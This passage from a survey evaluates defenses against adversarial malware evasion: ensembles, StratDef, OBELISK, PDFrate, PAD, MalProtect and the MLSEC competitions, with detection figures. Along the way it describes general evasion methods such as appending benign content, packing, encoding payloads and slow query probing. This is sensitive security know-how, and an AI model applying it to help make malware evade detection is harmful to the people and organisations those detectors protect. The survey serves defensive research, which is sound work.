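A defender can also harden each model before combining them. Li and Li studied this approach in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020). They also both worked on a similar design for a public competition. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes that design and tests it on Drebin's features.

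One ensemble defense averages the outputs of five neural networks. Each network is adversarially trained on simulated attacks that can add or remove features. Each also uses a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a sample from a corrupted copy, so that small changes have less effect on the network's internal representation.

The table gives the false-positive rate and the share of malware detected, first without an attack and then under three white-box attacks.

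| Model | False positives | No attack | Adding a few features | Imitating benign apps | Changing many features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.32% | 96.3% | 0% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 1.78% | 96.8% | 60.8% | 68.3% | 90.4% |
| Same, with autoencoder | 1.69% | 96.8% | 81.1% | 69.1% | 85.5% |
| Five of these, averaged | 2.46% | 97.5% | 91.8% | 79.8% | 73.6% |

The ensemble's detection rate was over 10 points higher than a single hardened network's under two of the attacks, but 12 points lower under the third. Its average over all nine white-box attacks was 89.1%. An attacker with full knowledge would choose the most effective attack, so the lowest result is a better guide than the average. The ensemble's lowest result was 73.6%, less than five points above the 69.1% for one hardened network with an autoencoder.

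Even this gain is uncertain, because the ensemble also had more false positives and the researchers did not compare the models at the same false positive rate. The five networks used the same training data and features, so they differed mainly in their random starting weights and probably shared many weaknesses.

The attacks edited feature vectors, and some of the results would not have been working malware. Li and colleagues built ten altered apps and ran them in an emulator. Five failed, compared with two of the originals.

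### The AICS 2019 challenge

MIT Lincoln Laboratory organized the competition for the 2019 workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS). Entrants had to sort Windows malware into five classes, including viruses, worms and trojans. The organizers had altered some of the test samples but did not reveal which ones or how, and they replaced the feature names with numbers. All the samples were malware, so the challenge didn't measure false positives on benign files.

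The organizers averaged F1 over the five classes, once for unaltered samples and once for altered ones. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two averages. Li and colleagues won with an ensemble of ten networks that scored 73.6%. After the organizers released the correct labels, the team compared simpler versions.

| Model | F1, unaltered | F1, altered | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.9% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
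| Trained on small simulated changes | 88.0% | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| Same, with features reduced to yes/no | 87.9% | 59.9% | 71.2% |
| Five of these, combined | 88.6% | 63.0% | 73.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training each network on simulated changes, which raised F1 on altered samples by 24 points. Combining five networks added only three points.

The ensemble also did worse against the hidden attacks than against the known ones. It classified 76.0% of the altered challenge samples correctly, compared with an average of 98.5% on Drebin's features when the attacker worked from a substitute model. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to not knowing the attacks, but the tasks also differed, since the challenge required sorting malware into five classes and the Drebin test required separating malware from benign apps.

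### Choosing a model at random

StratDef is a moving-target defense for malware detection. It works in four steps:

1. Train many candidates, including decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, with and without other defenses such as adversarial training.
2. Attack the candidates and score each one on accuracy, F1 and its error rates.
3. Keep either the five best candidates or the best one of each kind. The second option is meant to reduce transfer.
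4. Give each model a probability, and draw one model at random for every file.

One version sets each model's probability of being chosen by its rank. With five models, the best has a probability of 5/15, the next 4/15, and the worst 1/15. Another version treats the choice of model as a game between attacker and defender and calculates the defender's best mix. Rashid and Such also tried equal probabilities, which did worse than either version because the defense then used its weak models as often as its strong ones.

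In the hardest test on Drebin's data, StratDef classified up to 52.6% of the altered malware correctly. Majority voting with the same models reached at most 30%, and an ordinary neural network reached 7%. But some single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50%, so most of StratDef's robustness may come from including these models. Choosing one model of each kind helped only slightly. The test also favored StratDef because the researchers used the same attack data to choose its models and to evaluate it.

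StratDef is clearly faster than voting. It runs one model per file and takes about as long as a single-model defense, while a voting system has to wait for every model to finish.

### Testing a randomized model on its average behavior

A randomized defense can give the same file different verdicts, so one verdict reveals little about the defense's robustness. Suppose a defense uses models A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an altered file evades A and C. The defense detects the file 30% of the time. If the attacker submits it three times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If each computer in a company draws its own model, about 70% of them will let the file through.

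A tester should therefore look for the altered sample with the lowest average detection rate:

min<sub>x′ in Δ(x)</sub> Σ p<sub>i</sub> · d<sub>i</sub>(x′)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of choosing model *i*, and d<sub>i</sub>(x′) is 1 if that model flags x′ and 0 if it doesn't. If one altered sample fools every model, the average is zero and the random choice gives no protection.

An attack that relies on single verdicts can miss such a sample. It may discard a useful change because a strong model was selected, or keep a useless one because a weak model was. The attack then fails because of noisy feedback, and the defense looks more robust than it is. A tester with full access can calculate the average directly, and one without it can estimate it by submitting each candidate many times.

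Rashid and Such submitted each altered sample to StratDef 100 times. On Drebin's data, samples that transferred to StratDef passed 95% of the time on average, so the random choice of model made almost no difference. It had more effect on the Windows dataset, where the average was 53%, and on the newer Android dataset, where it was 65%.

They also tested three other moving-target defenses, and altered samples that evaded these defenses did so on all 100 attempts. DeepMTD makes copies of one neural network with slightly different weights and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Morphence also derives its models from one network, trains some of them on attacks, and replaces them after a set number of queries. MTDeep uses game theory to choose between models, but its best strategy can be to use the same model every time. Models derived from one network are likely to share its weaknesses,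 so replacing them may not stop an altered sample from working.

When the attacker instead altered each sample step by step based on the defense's outputs, the average evasion rate across the defenses was 72% on Drebin's data, 69% on the Windows dataset and 90% on the newer Android dataset. StratDef held evasion to about 20% on Drebin's data, one of the two best results. But this attack stopped as soon as a sample passed once, so some successes may have been luck, and an attack on StratDef's average behavior might have found samples that pass more reliably.

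### Layers from cheap to costly checks

A layered system uses its slowest model on only some of the files. SLIFER, a Windows pipeline that Ponte, Trizna and colleagues presented in 2025, is an early academic example. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built on that work with OBELISK, which has three layers:

1. **Signatures.** 236 byte patterns identify known malware, and a list of 2,648 file fingerprints identifies known Windows files. This takes hundredths of a second.
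2. **Static analysis.** Boosted trees classify the file from its Ember features, which take about 0.26 seconds to extract.
3. **Dynamic analysis.** An emulator imitates Windows and records what the program does, and a neural network classifies the report. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds.

In the standard arrangement, the first two layers can flag a file, but only the third can clear it, unless it is on the list of known Windows files. Every benign program not on that list therefore goes through emulation. About half the test files were benign, and the average time was at least four seconds per file. In a service where nearly all files are benign, the average would approach eight seconds. Checking a million files a day would then keep more than 90 emulators running continuously, though the list of known files would reduce that number.

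The other arrangements let the static model clear files too. It labels a file benign if its estimated probability of malware is at most δ, and malicious if that probability is at least 1 − δ. Only files in between go to emulation. With δ = 0.037, for example, those are the files rated between 3.7% and 96.3%.

Ponte and colleagues tested 12 values of δ with three ways of training the models. They set every system to a false-positive rate of about 1%. The robustness column summarizes attacks that added content to 700 malicious programs. A program counts as evading detection if any attack on it worked.

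| Can the static model clear files? | Training data | Time per file | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | All | At least 4 seconds | Best in almost every test |
| Yes | All | Mostly about a tenth of that | Close to the best at middle values of δ |
| Yes | Static model: only files the signatures leave undecided | Mostly about a tenth | Close to the best at middle values of δ |
| Yes | Both models: only files the earlier layers leave undecided | Mostly about a tenth | Worst |

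The last arrangement needed far fewer emulated programs, so it trained much faster than the other three, which took at least 100 hours. With δ = 0.037, it still detected about 96% of unaltered malware, so it would have looked like an excellent choice in a test without attacks.

Under attack, the same setting let an attacker get a final benign verdict by fooling only the static model, and the dynamic model, trained on just 3,373 reports, stopped almost nothing that reached it. Very small values of δ weren't ideal either, probably because they sent more malware to the dynamic model, which was less accurate. The researchers recommend training on all the data with δ at about 0.003 for an operator who has the resources for that training but needs fast verdicts.

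### What signature rules add

The signatures classified about 13% of the ordinary test files correctly and raised almost no false alarms. Ponte and colleagues had discarded every rule that matched a benign training file. This lowers detection somewhat, but a signature has no threshold to adjust, so removing bad rules is the simplest way to control its errors.

Signatures contributed more under attack. In the standard arrangement, they stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the rules and about 25% when the attacker did. One reason is that content copied from benign programs to fool the static model can itself match a rule. Attackers who know the rules can avoid such content, and the rules are hard to keep secret because products often store them on users' computers.

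These tests probably overstate the system's robustness. The attacks targeted only the first two layers, or substitutes for them, and the researchers then checked whether the modified programs evaded the whole system. Attacking the whole system directly would have meant waiting for the emulator after every change. No attack tried to change a program's behavior to fool the dynamic model.

A layered system also needs a rule for files that a layer can't process. Calling them malicious creates false alarms, while calling them benign gives attackers a reason to crash the emulator. Ponte and colleagues cite SLIFER as evidence that this choice affects measured performance, and they excluded such files from their own tests.

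Attacks can slow the system down even when they fail. Added content makes files larger and feature extraction slower, and a sample that gets past the first two layers takes several seconds to emulate. An attacker might be able to overload the dynamic layer this way, a question the researchers leave to future work.

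## Detecting manipulated samples and repeated probing

In a layered system like OBELISK, the fast model can abstain, giving no verdict and leaving the file to slower analysis, so it doesn't have to classify every altered file correctly. The defender then has to detect that someone has tampered with a file, or that the file is too unlike the training data for the model's verdict to be reliable. This looks easier than classifying the altered file correctly. A series of similar files can also reveal an attacker who is learning by querying the classifier, even if each file looks harmless by itself.

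A test of such a defense has to report both the evasion rate and how many ordinary files go to review, because a system that abstained on every file would have an evasion rate of zero.

### Disagreement inside an ensemble

The PDF detector PDFrate is a random forest, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Normally, a score above 50% means the file is malicious. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, instead treat scores between 25% and 75% as uncertain. If *v* is the share of trees voting "malicious", they define the trees' agreement as:

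A = 2 · |v − 0.5|

If 400 of 1,000 trees vote "malicious", the agreement is 0.2. A simple majority would clear the file, but the uncertain band covers any agreement below 0.5, so the file goes to review.

Each tree learns from a different random part of the training data and features. The trees mostly agree on files that resemble the training data, but they extrapolate differently on unfamiliar files, so their votes split.

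Smutz and Stavrou tested two versions of PDFrate, one trained on the public Contagio set of 10,000 documents and the other on a university's collection of more than 100,000. Each row of the table shows the outcomes for 100 altered malicious documents.

| Attack | Training data | Cleared | Uncertain | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy content added, attacker knows the features | Contagio | 2 | 96 | 2 |
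| Decoy content added, attacker also knows the model type and training data | Contagio | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Script placed in a benign document | Contagio | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Script placed in a benign document | University | 0 | 77 | 23 |
| Malicious PDF hidden in a benign one | Contagio | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Malicious PDF hidden in a benign one | University | 81 | 19 | 0 |

With ordinary majority voting, 95 of the 100 documents in the second row would have passed. The uncertain band helped least when the malicious PDF was in a compressed part of the file that PDFrate didn't unpack. The features then barely reflected the malicious content, so there was little basis for disagreement among the trees. Once extracted, the hidden document scored at least 97.6% with both versions.

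These attacks came from earlier studies, so the attackers had no particular reason to aim for a score below 25% rather than just below 50%. An adaptive attacker would probably do better.

The band also caught unfamiliar malware that had not been altered to evade detection. Smutz and Stavrou built a random forest on a reduced set of Drebin's features and withheld one malware family at a time from training. On average, the forest marked 75.2% of the withheld family as uncertain and flagged another 8.2% as malicious, while Drebin's linear model detected 50.6%.

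Whether disagreement between models is informative depends on how the models differ. In another test, 100 support vector machines voted on PDFs altered to evade a single machine. When each machine used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged or marked as uncertain at least 92 of 100 altered documents. When each used 12.5%, the ensemble caught at most five. When the machines used all the features but were trained on different samples, it caught none.

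In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023) record which end point a sample reaches in each tree, which gives more detail than the vote count. They flag the sample if its combination of end points is far from every combination in a reference set. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani address the same problem for detectors that monitor a car's internal network.

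### The cost of review

Smutz and Stavrou also ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious. The university version flagged all the malicious documents outright, so the 455 documents it marked as uncertain, or 0.46%, were all benign. The Contagio version marked 1,611 benign documents and 19 malicious ones as uncertain.

A wider band catches more evasions but sends more files to review. The table shows this tradeoff for the university version on 100 documents with decoy content.

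| Uncertain band | Benign files sent to review | Altered malware cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84 |
| 35% to 65% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.46% | 7 |
| 10% to 90% | 1.27% | 0 |

With the 25% to 75% band, the Android forest sent about 4.5% of benign apps to review, ten times the rate for PDFs. At that rate, the hypothetical service that checks 999,000 benign files a day would send about 45,000 of them to review, compared with 4,600 at the PDF rate.

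How practical this is depends on who or what reviews the files. At OBELISK's emulation time of 8.1 seconds per file, one emulator would take about ten hours to process 4,600 files. An analyst spending ten minutes on each would need more than 750 hours. Most abstentions therefore have to go to an automatic second stage, which should use different information from the first so that the same changes don't fool both.

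Reviewed files also make good training data. Smutz and Stavrou took 10,000 more documents from the network and expanded the Contagio training set with only the 200 that scored above 25%. The number of uncertain benign documents fell from 1,611 to 209, nearly as low as the 182 they got by adding all 10,000. But 14 of the 273 malicious documents dropped below 50%, so they stayed in the uncertain band only because it extends down to 25%.

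### PAD's learned detector

A defender can also train a separate model to recognize altered samples. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, pair an Android malware classifier with such a detector and combine their outputs as follows:

| Classifier's label | No alarm from the detector | Alarm from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Benign | Benign | Not sure |

Both models are neural networks that use the same 10,000 yes/no features. The detector starts from a simple exercise, which is to tell real apps from copies in which a random half or more of the features are switched on. Adversarial training then hardens both networks together:

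1. A simulated attacker looks for a version of each malicious app that raises the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's alarm score low.
2. At each step, it tries three kinds of gradient-based change and keeps the one that works best.
3. Training updates the classifier to label the result malicious and the detector to raise an alarm on it.

The attacker maximizes F(x′) − λ·ψ(x′), where F is the classifier's loss, ψ is the alarm score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. An ordinary network's loss has many peaks, so a search can get stuck on a low one. Li and colleagues restrict the detector so that ψ is convex, or bowl-shaped. If λ is large enough, subtracting λ·ψ leaves a function with a single peak, which the search can reliably approach.

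The PAD paper proves that the search approaches the best attack as the number of steps grows, but the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 100 steps and 10,000 features, the guarantee allows the search to miss at least 99% of the possible improvement. On one of the two datasets, the measured surface curved upward in some directions, so the condition for a single peak didn't fully hold. The case for PAD therefore depends on attack tests.

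Those tests show how much an adaptive attack matters. The table gives the share of Drebin malware that each system detected under a mixture of gradient attacks.

| System | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets both models |
|---|---|---|
| Detector based on the classifier's internal values | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| Detector trained on attacks against the classifier alone | 96.8% | 0% |
| PAD's detector without adversarial training | 96.6% | 0.1% |
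| PAD | 97.6% | 89.1% |

Without joint training, the detectors gave almost no protection against an attacker who took them into account. Adversarial training of the classifier without a detector achieved 80.6% in the same test. When the attack restarted several times from its own best result, that figure fell to 69.6%, compared with 88.7% for PAD. On Malscan, a second Android collection, the gap was wider, with 47.1% for adversarial training alone and 83.5% for PAD, and the two models had similar false-positive rates.

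PAD did much worse against an attacker who imitated 30 benign apps in turn and kept any version that passed. This attacker needed only the system's answers. PAD stopped 74.3% of these attacks on the Drebin collection and 53.7% on Malscan. Giving attacked samples more weight in training raised the Drebin figure to 85.3% but lowered F1 on unaltered apps to 78.1%.

PAD also raised the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.45% to 2.36% on the Drebin collection and from 2.7% to 8.6% on Malscan. These rates don't include benign apps marked "not sure". Li and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of the apps in a separate validation set.

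The detector had also partly become a second malware classifier. As Li and colleagues lowered its threshold to flag more apps, it removed mainly unaltered malware. This follows from its training, because all the attacked samples it learned from began as malware.

### Whether detection is easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector withstands changes to any ten features. It labels the original file correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every version within ten changes. A defender can turn it into a classifier that withstands five changes:

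1. Run the detector on the file and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the file, search all versions within five changes for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original file is one of those versions. Any version it finds is at most five changes from the altered file, which is at most five changes from the original. The version is therefore at most ten changes from the original, so the detector's label is correct.

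Conversely, a classifier that withstands five changes can be turned into a detector that withstands ten. The detector rejects any file that has a differently labeled version within five changes. In principle, then, letting a defense reject samples at most doubles the size of the changes it can withstand.

The search is usually impractical. A sample with 10,000 yes/no features has about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> versions within five changes. Tramèr uses the result mainly to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. Researchers later broke many of the 14.

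The theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors of altered files, because a fast detector may exist even if the matching classifier would take too long to run. The proof also requires distance to be the same in both directions, which isn't true for additive attacks. If an attacker adds an entire benign app to a malicious one, the search in step 2 has to remove content to get back to the original. It might remove the malicious part instead, find the genuine benign app and return the wrong label.

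The theorem also does not imply that either task is hard. The decoy content in the PDFrate tests sat in unused space just before the end of the file. A detector can flag anything there, and a classifier can discard it before extracting features, so both tasks are easy for this change. Some entries in the evasion competitions used structural checks of this kind.

Such checks have to allow for oddities in legitimate files. The PDF standard permits content in that unused space, and honest developers pack their programs, use unusual compilers and leave header fields wrong. A rule that flags every oddity would mostly flag legitimate files. It would also flag the same developers repeatedly, since each new version of their software is likely to break the same rule. The defender should therefore count how often a rule matches benign files from many sources before deciding whether it should block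 a file or only send it to review.

### Remembering earlier queries

Stateful defenses look for an attack in the series of files a service receives. Rashid and Such (2023) designed one, *MalProtect*, for malware classifiers. It stores the feature vectors of the last 10,000 queries from all users.

The basic measure of similarity is the number of features that differ between two queries. MalProtect finds the stored query closest to the new one and calculates:

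score = (average distance in the training data − distance to the closest query) / average distance in the training data

If training samples differ in 60 features on average and the closest stored query differs from the new one in six, the score is 0.9. An attacker can lower this score by adding many unrelated features. But malware has to keep the features it needs to function, so a second score counts the features that the new query shares with a stored one.

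Four more scores measure whether the query has unusually many features and how badly an autoencoder trained on legitimate samples reconstructs it. A small model combines all six scores. If it detects an attack, the service returns "malicious" regardless of the classifier's output, so the attacker gets no direct sign of the defense.

Rashid and Such simulated an attacker who knew the training data and copied features from benign programs into malware, though they edited feature vectors rather than building programs. Without a stateful defense, the average evasion rate peaked at 84% to 94% on three datasets. MalProtect reduced it to between 5% and 13%, and usually detected the attack within about six queries. A simpler defense that only looked for stored queries differing in fewer than ten features left average evasion rates of 44% to 71%, because the attacker changed many features at a time.

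MalProtect's most influential score compares the autoencoder's error on the new query with its errors on the training data, and doesn't use the stored queries. MalProtect's protection therefore seems to come more from detecting unusual individual files than from comparing them with earlier queries.

An attacker with full knowledge of MalProtect did not do significantly better. But this attacker used a modified version of the ordinary attack, making smaller additions and removing some features at each step. The modified attack didn't search directly for files with a low alarm score, as the attacks on PAD did, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness.

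### Many accounts, slow queries and privacy

Some stateful defenses keep a separate history for each account, and an attacker can defeat them by spreading queries over many accounts. MalProtect's shared history avoids this problem.

Slow probing is harder to detect. In a service that receives a million files a day, a history of 10,000 queries covers about 14 minutes, so queries further apart than that never appear in it together. Rashid and Such acknowledge this weakness but consider such an attack less practical, partly because the attacker would have to know the length of the history. That is only a modest obstacle, since an attacker can wait longer than necessary between queries, and most successful attacks in their tests needed 100 queries or fewer.

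MalProtect's search time grows in proportion to the number of queries in its history. With 10,000 stored queries, it needed up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per query. At that rate, checking each file against a full day's history would take at least 40 seconds, and checking it against a month's would take 20 minutes. Faster hardware and better search methods would reduce these times.

A shared history can also cause false alarms. Rashid and Such report that MalProtect's false-positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone, but they filled the history with randomly chosen samples. A real service receives many slightly different versions of the same legitimate program, which look much like an attacker's series of small changes. A defender should test the system on a real stream of queries, including software updates, before letting it block anything.

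Storing queries also raises privacy questions. An Android app's feature vector can include network addresses and component names that identify a company's unreleased product, and a shared query history stores such data from many customers in one place. Blacklight, an earlier stateful defense, compares hashes (short codes computed from the queries), which reveal less than full feature vectors. Even with hashes, a defense must keep some record of every customer's files for longer to catch slower attacks.

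Query monitoring can't detect an attacker who tests files on a private copy of the product or on a substitute model. If the classifier is hosted in the cloud, attackers have to send their test files to the vendor to get the classifier's actual verdicts.

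## How submitted defenses fared in the 2019 to 2021 evasion competitions

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers who designed a defense also chose the attacks on it. They have little reason to look for more attacks once their first ones fail, and they tend to test for weaknesses they already had in mind. Sec-SVM, for example, held up fairly well in its designers' tests, but another group's attack on real apps, in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, evaded it every time. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) argue that the lack of comprehensive evaluation frameworks limits what is known about the robustness of such defenses.

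From 2019 to 2021, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) gave outsiders a reason to try harder to evade Windows malware classifiers. Each year, contestants received 50 malicious programs and tried to alter them to get past as many classifiers as possible. They earned a point for each classifier that an altered program evaded, provided the program still behaved like the original in a sandbox.

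### 2019: three public models

The first edition had no defender track. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* lists the targets as MalConv, its non-negative version, and boosted trees on Ember features. Attackers had the code and parameters of all three, so this was a white-box test. The maximum score was 150 points.

The organizers set the thresholds so that every model detected all 50 original programs. At those thresholds, the decision trees had a false-positive rate below 0.5%, but both byte-level models flagged more than half of benign files.

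According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, about 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one model. William Fleshman reached 150 points on August 28, and a second contestant did so a few hours later. Microsoft (2020), which sponsored the next edition, writes that dozens of other researchers achieved high scores, which is hard to reconcile with only 11 people evading any model.

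Contestants mostly appended data, added sections with content from benign programs, or packed the files. Non-negative MalConv missed all 50 of the winner's altered programs even though it flagged most benign files. This is further evidence that non-negative weights don't make a byte-level model robust.

### 2020: the first submitted defenses

The 2020 edition added a defender track and gave attackers only black-box access, with a benign or malicious verdict for each file. A defense had to detect at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of benign files and answer within five seconds. The organizers checked these requirements on files the entrants had not seen.

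Only two submitted defenses qualified. A team at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany submitted PEberus, and SECRET, a security research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, submitted needforspeed. The organizers added a baseline trained on Ember. The counts below come from SECRET (2020), and the percentages come from *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020), the PEberus team's own account.

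| Defense | Evasions | Share of validated attack files that passed |
|---|---|---|
| PEberus | 65 | 23% |
| needforspeed | 165 | 58% |
| Ember baseline | 270 | 94% |

The two columns agree if there were about 286 validated files. The organizers validated a file's behavior only after it had evaded at least one defense, so the percentages leave out every file that all three defenses caught. The percentages are useful for comparing the defenses but overstate how often a typical attempt succeeded.

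Among the attackers, the group SECRET was the first to reach the maximum score, but ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries, and Ryan Reeves overtook SECRET in the final hours. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) explains that a bug had made the system accept every altered program as valid for the last five days, even those that crashed. Once the organizers corrected this, SECRET was first again.

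### How PEberus worked

PEberus combined several defenses and labeled a file malicious if any of them raised an alarm. A file went through them in this order:

1. **Checks for unused space.** Three simple rules looked for data in the gaps between a program's sections, an unusually large amount of data after the last section, and duplicate sections.
2. **Four Ember-based models.** All were boosted trees without header features. The first used every other Ember feature. The second ignored bytes beyond the program's size in memory, and left text strings out of its byte statistics. The last two used a smaller feature set that was harder to manipulate, and differed only in whether they learned from the 2017 or the 2018 Ember data.
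3. **A monotonic model.** It counted patterns of three bytes with gaps between them, so adding benign content could not lower its score. The team trained it on 22,000 files.
4. **Signature rules.** The team kept only public rules that matched malware and no benign file in its collection.
5. **Query monitoring.** PEberus stored every file it had classified as malicious. If a later file passed all the other parts but had byte statistics close to those of a stored one, PEberus flagged it too.

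Every file that passed the first checks went through the models in the second and third steps and the signature rules. Because an alarm from any part was enough to flag a file, the false alarms of every part added up, and this affected the design of the query monitor. Quiring and colleagues considered having it store benign files as well, which would have revealed a series of similar probes even if they all passed. They decided against it because the organizers might submit the same benign files repeatedly to check the false-positive rate, and each repeat could have set off an alarm.

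### What PEberus stopped

Quiring and colleagues report results by type of attack and give no figures for the separate components.

| Change to the malware | Result against PEberus |
|---|---|
| Hiding it in encoded form inside a new program | All 50 programs passed |
| Adding a self-made digital signature | 18% of programs passed |
| Adding benign content, chosen by an automated search | None passed |

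The last row is the most encouraging, since adding benign content had worked well for attackers the year before. PEberus addressed this attack with its checks for unused space, monotonic model and reduced feature sets. A defender who wants to copy the design can't tell from these results which of the three are necessary.

The average in the first row understates the best attacker's success. SECRET, the team behind the second-placed defense, got all 50 programs past PEberus, the winning defense, and accounts for at least 50 of the 65 evasions. It used only 741 queries because it tested its files on its own models first, which left the query monitor with few queries to analyze.

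Quiring and colleagues recommend adding dynamic analysis to catch encoded programs. They had left it out because of the five-second limit, which OBELISK's emulator would also have exceeded.

### 2021: six submitted defenses

More than 120 contestants registered in 2021, and six submitted defenses qualified. The organizers banned new programs that write the original malware to disk, the approach that had defeated every defense in 2020, but still allowed attackers to decode malware in memory. Queries were unlimited, but attackers had to wait an hour between submissions to the sandbox. The 50 programs included more file types, such as installers.

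SECRET (2021) published these unofficial counts near the end of the contest. Mosquera, who built A1, gives the same numbers for the top three.

| Defense | Evasions |
|---|---|
| secret | 162 |
| A1 | 193 |
| kipple | 231 |
| scanner_only_v1 | 714 |
| model2_thresh_90 | 734 |
| submission 3 | 1,840 |

Mosquera expected attackers to get through eventually and designed A1 to slow them down. Its first layer compared each file with malware that A1 had already detected, using a fingerprint of parts that are hard to change, such as the first section. A1 then applied boosted trees trained on Ember, along with ten structural rules. Three of the rules came from PEberus, and others flagged packed files, wrong checksums and programs with more than 20 sections.

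In the remaining layers, two models examined only the section where the program starts running, and another was trained on SOREL, a second large public dataset. The last layer was a randomized ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data. Mosquera doesn't report what each layer caught or how many benign files the structural rules flagged.

The third-placed entry, *kipple* (Applebaum, 2021), also combined models, using three alongside the organizers' sample query monitor. One of the models at first flagged every benign program in Applebaum's own collection, because the tool that generated its malicious training samples had used those programs as templates. He raised that model's threshold and added a fixed list of known benign files, which prevents false alarms only on the files it contains.

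### How the winning defense won

SECRET's winning entry was a single random forest with no query monitoring or structural rules. The group had tested several versions on altered malware from earlier contests. The previous year's model detected 0.3% of it. Removing features that count strings and adding more text fields from the file raised detection to 11.7%, and changing how text was turned into numbers raised it to 27.5%.

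The final version detected 99.7%. SECRET had added the 50 altered programs from 2020 to the training data and cleared a file only if the forest rated it at least 75% likely to be benign. Those 50 programs were also in the test set, which inflates the result somewhat, but they were a small part of it. The stricter rule for clearing files probably explains much of the final increase in detection.

The model also produced many false positives. It flagged 2.57% of files from a fresh Windows installation but still passed the organizers' 1% test. It classified almost everything in SECRET's other collections of benign software as malware. SECRET concludes that the organizers' benign files were too limited and that "sometimes overfitting is rewarded". The group had made a similar complaint in 2020, when the competing models flagged most of the ordinary files in the Windows system folder.

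A1's extra 31 evasions are weak evidence against layered defenses, since the winner may just have flagged more files of every kind. However, SECRET's model sometimes ran out of memory and froze, and the contest counted files submitted during those periods as evasions. Without the freezes, it would have allowed fewer than 162 evasions.

### Under 0.2% or more than half

CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) claims that the top models were evaded less than 0.2% of the time across almost 90,000 submissions. Evasion rates for the same contest can be much higher, depending on what one counts.

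| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that evaded the winning defense | 162 of about 90,000 | 0.18% |
| Pairs of program and defense on which the best attacker succeeded | 196 of 300 | 65% |
| Programs that each top attacker got past all six defenses | 25 to 32 of 50 | 50% to 64% |

The first denominator is the number of attempts. SECRET lists ten attackers whose queries total 86,860, close to the organizers' figure. That total gives a rate of 0.19%. The runner-up's rate is slightly above 0.2% with either total. The second denominator is the 50 programs multiplied by the six defenses.

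The first rate is a weak indication of how safe a user would be. An attacker needs only one version of a program that works, and failed attempts barely matter when queries are unlimited. The rate also falls when someone sends many useless files. One contestant made 55,701 queries, 64% of the listed total, and scored 114 points. Without those queries, the winner's rate could have been as high as 0.5%.

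The attempt rate may also be too low by a factor of six. SECRET's attack team earned its 196 points with 600 queries, which CUJO AI calls one query for every two evasions. Those figures agree only if the team submitted about 100 files and each counted as six queries, one per defense. If the organizers counted everyone's queries this way, each defense received only about 15,000 attempts, and the winner's rate was 1.1%. CUJO AI doesn't define a query, so either reading is possible.

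The third row is the most informative for a defender. In 2021, the strongest contestants got at least half of the malware past the winning defense and the other five. This was better than in the two previous years, when the best attackers evaded everything. The defenses may have improved, but the new rule and the wider range of file types also made the attackers' task harder. For example, SECRET's main method didn't work on some of the installers.

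### How far to trust the rankings

Only five attackers took part in 2020, and SECRET lists ten for 2021. The evasion counts include repeated successes with the same malware, so they depend partly on how many working versions each attacker chose to submit. Without repeats, five attackers with 50 programs each could evade a defense at most 250 times, but they evaded the 2020 baseline 270 times. In 2021, the limit without repeats was 500 for ten attackers, but they evaded the last-placed defense 1,840 times.

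One contestant's habits could explain a gap of 31 evasions between first and second place, but could less easily explain the gap between 65 and 270 evasions, or between 231 and 714. The results are decent evidence that PEberus was harder to evade than an ordinary Ember model, and that the top three defenses in 2021 were harder to evade than the rest, but they are not enough to rank the top three against each other.

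The best attackers also submitted defenses. SECRET won the attack track in both years, and Mosquera came second in both tracks in 2021. CUJO AI attributes part of their success to close knowledge of their own defenses. SECRET developed its attacks against its own model and assumed they would transfer to the other models, which they mostly did. Its defense therefore faced a nearly white-box attacker, while defense-only contestants faced attackers who knew less about their models.

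All the defenses had to classify each file within a few seconds, and none of the teams that published a design used dynamic analysis. The results therefore apply to fast static filters, though the attacks also worked on other products. When SECRET submitted its 2021 files to VirusTotal, on average 73% of antivirus engines flagged the original malware and 49% flagged the altered versions.

The next edition had different targets. Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) describes contestants attacking face-recognition and phishing-detection systems.

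### The 2025 Android competition

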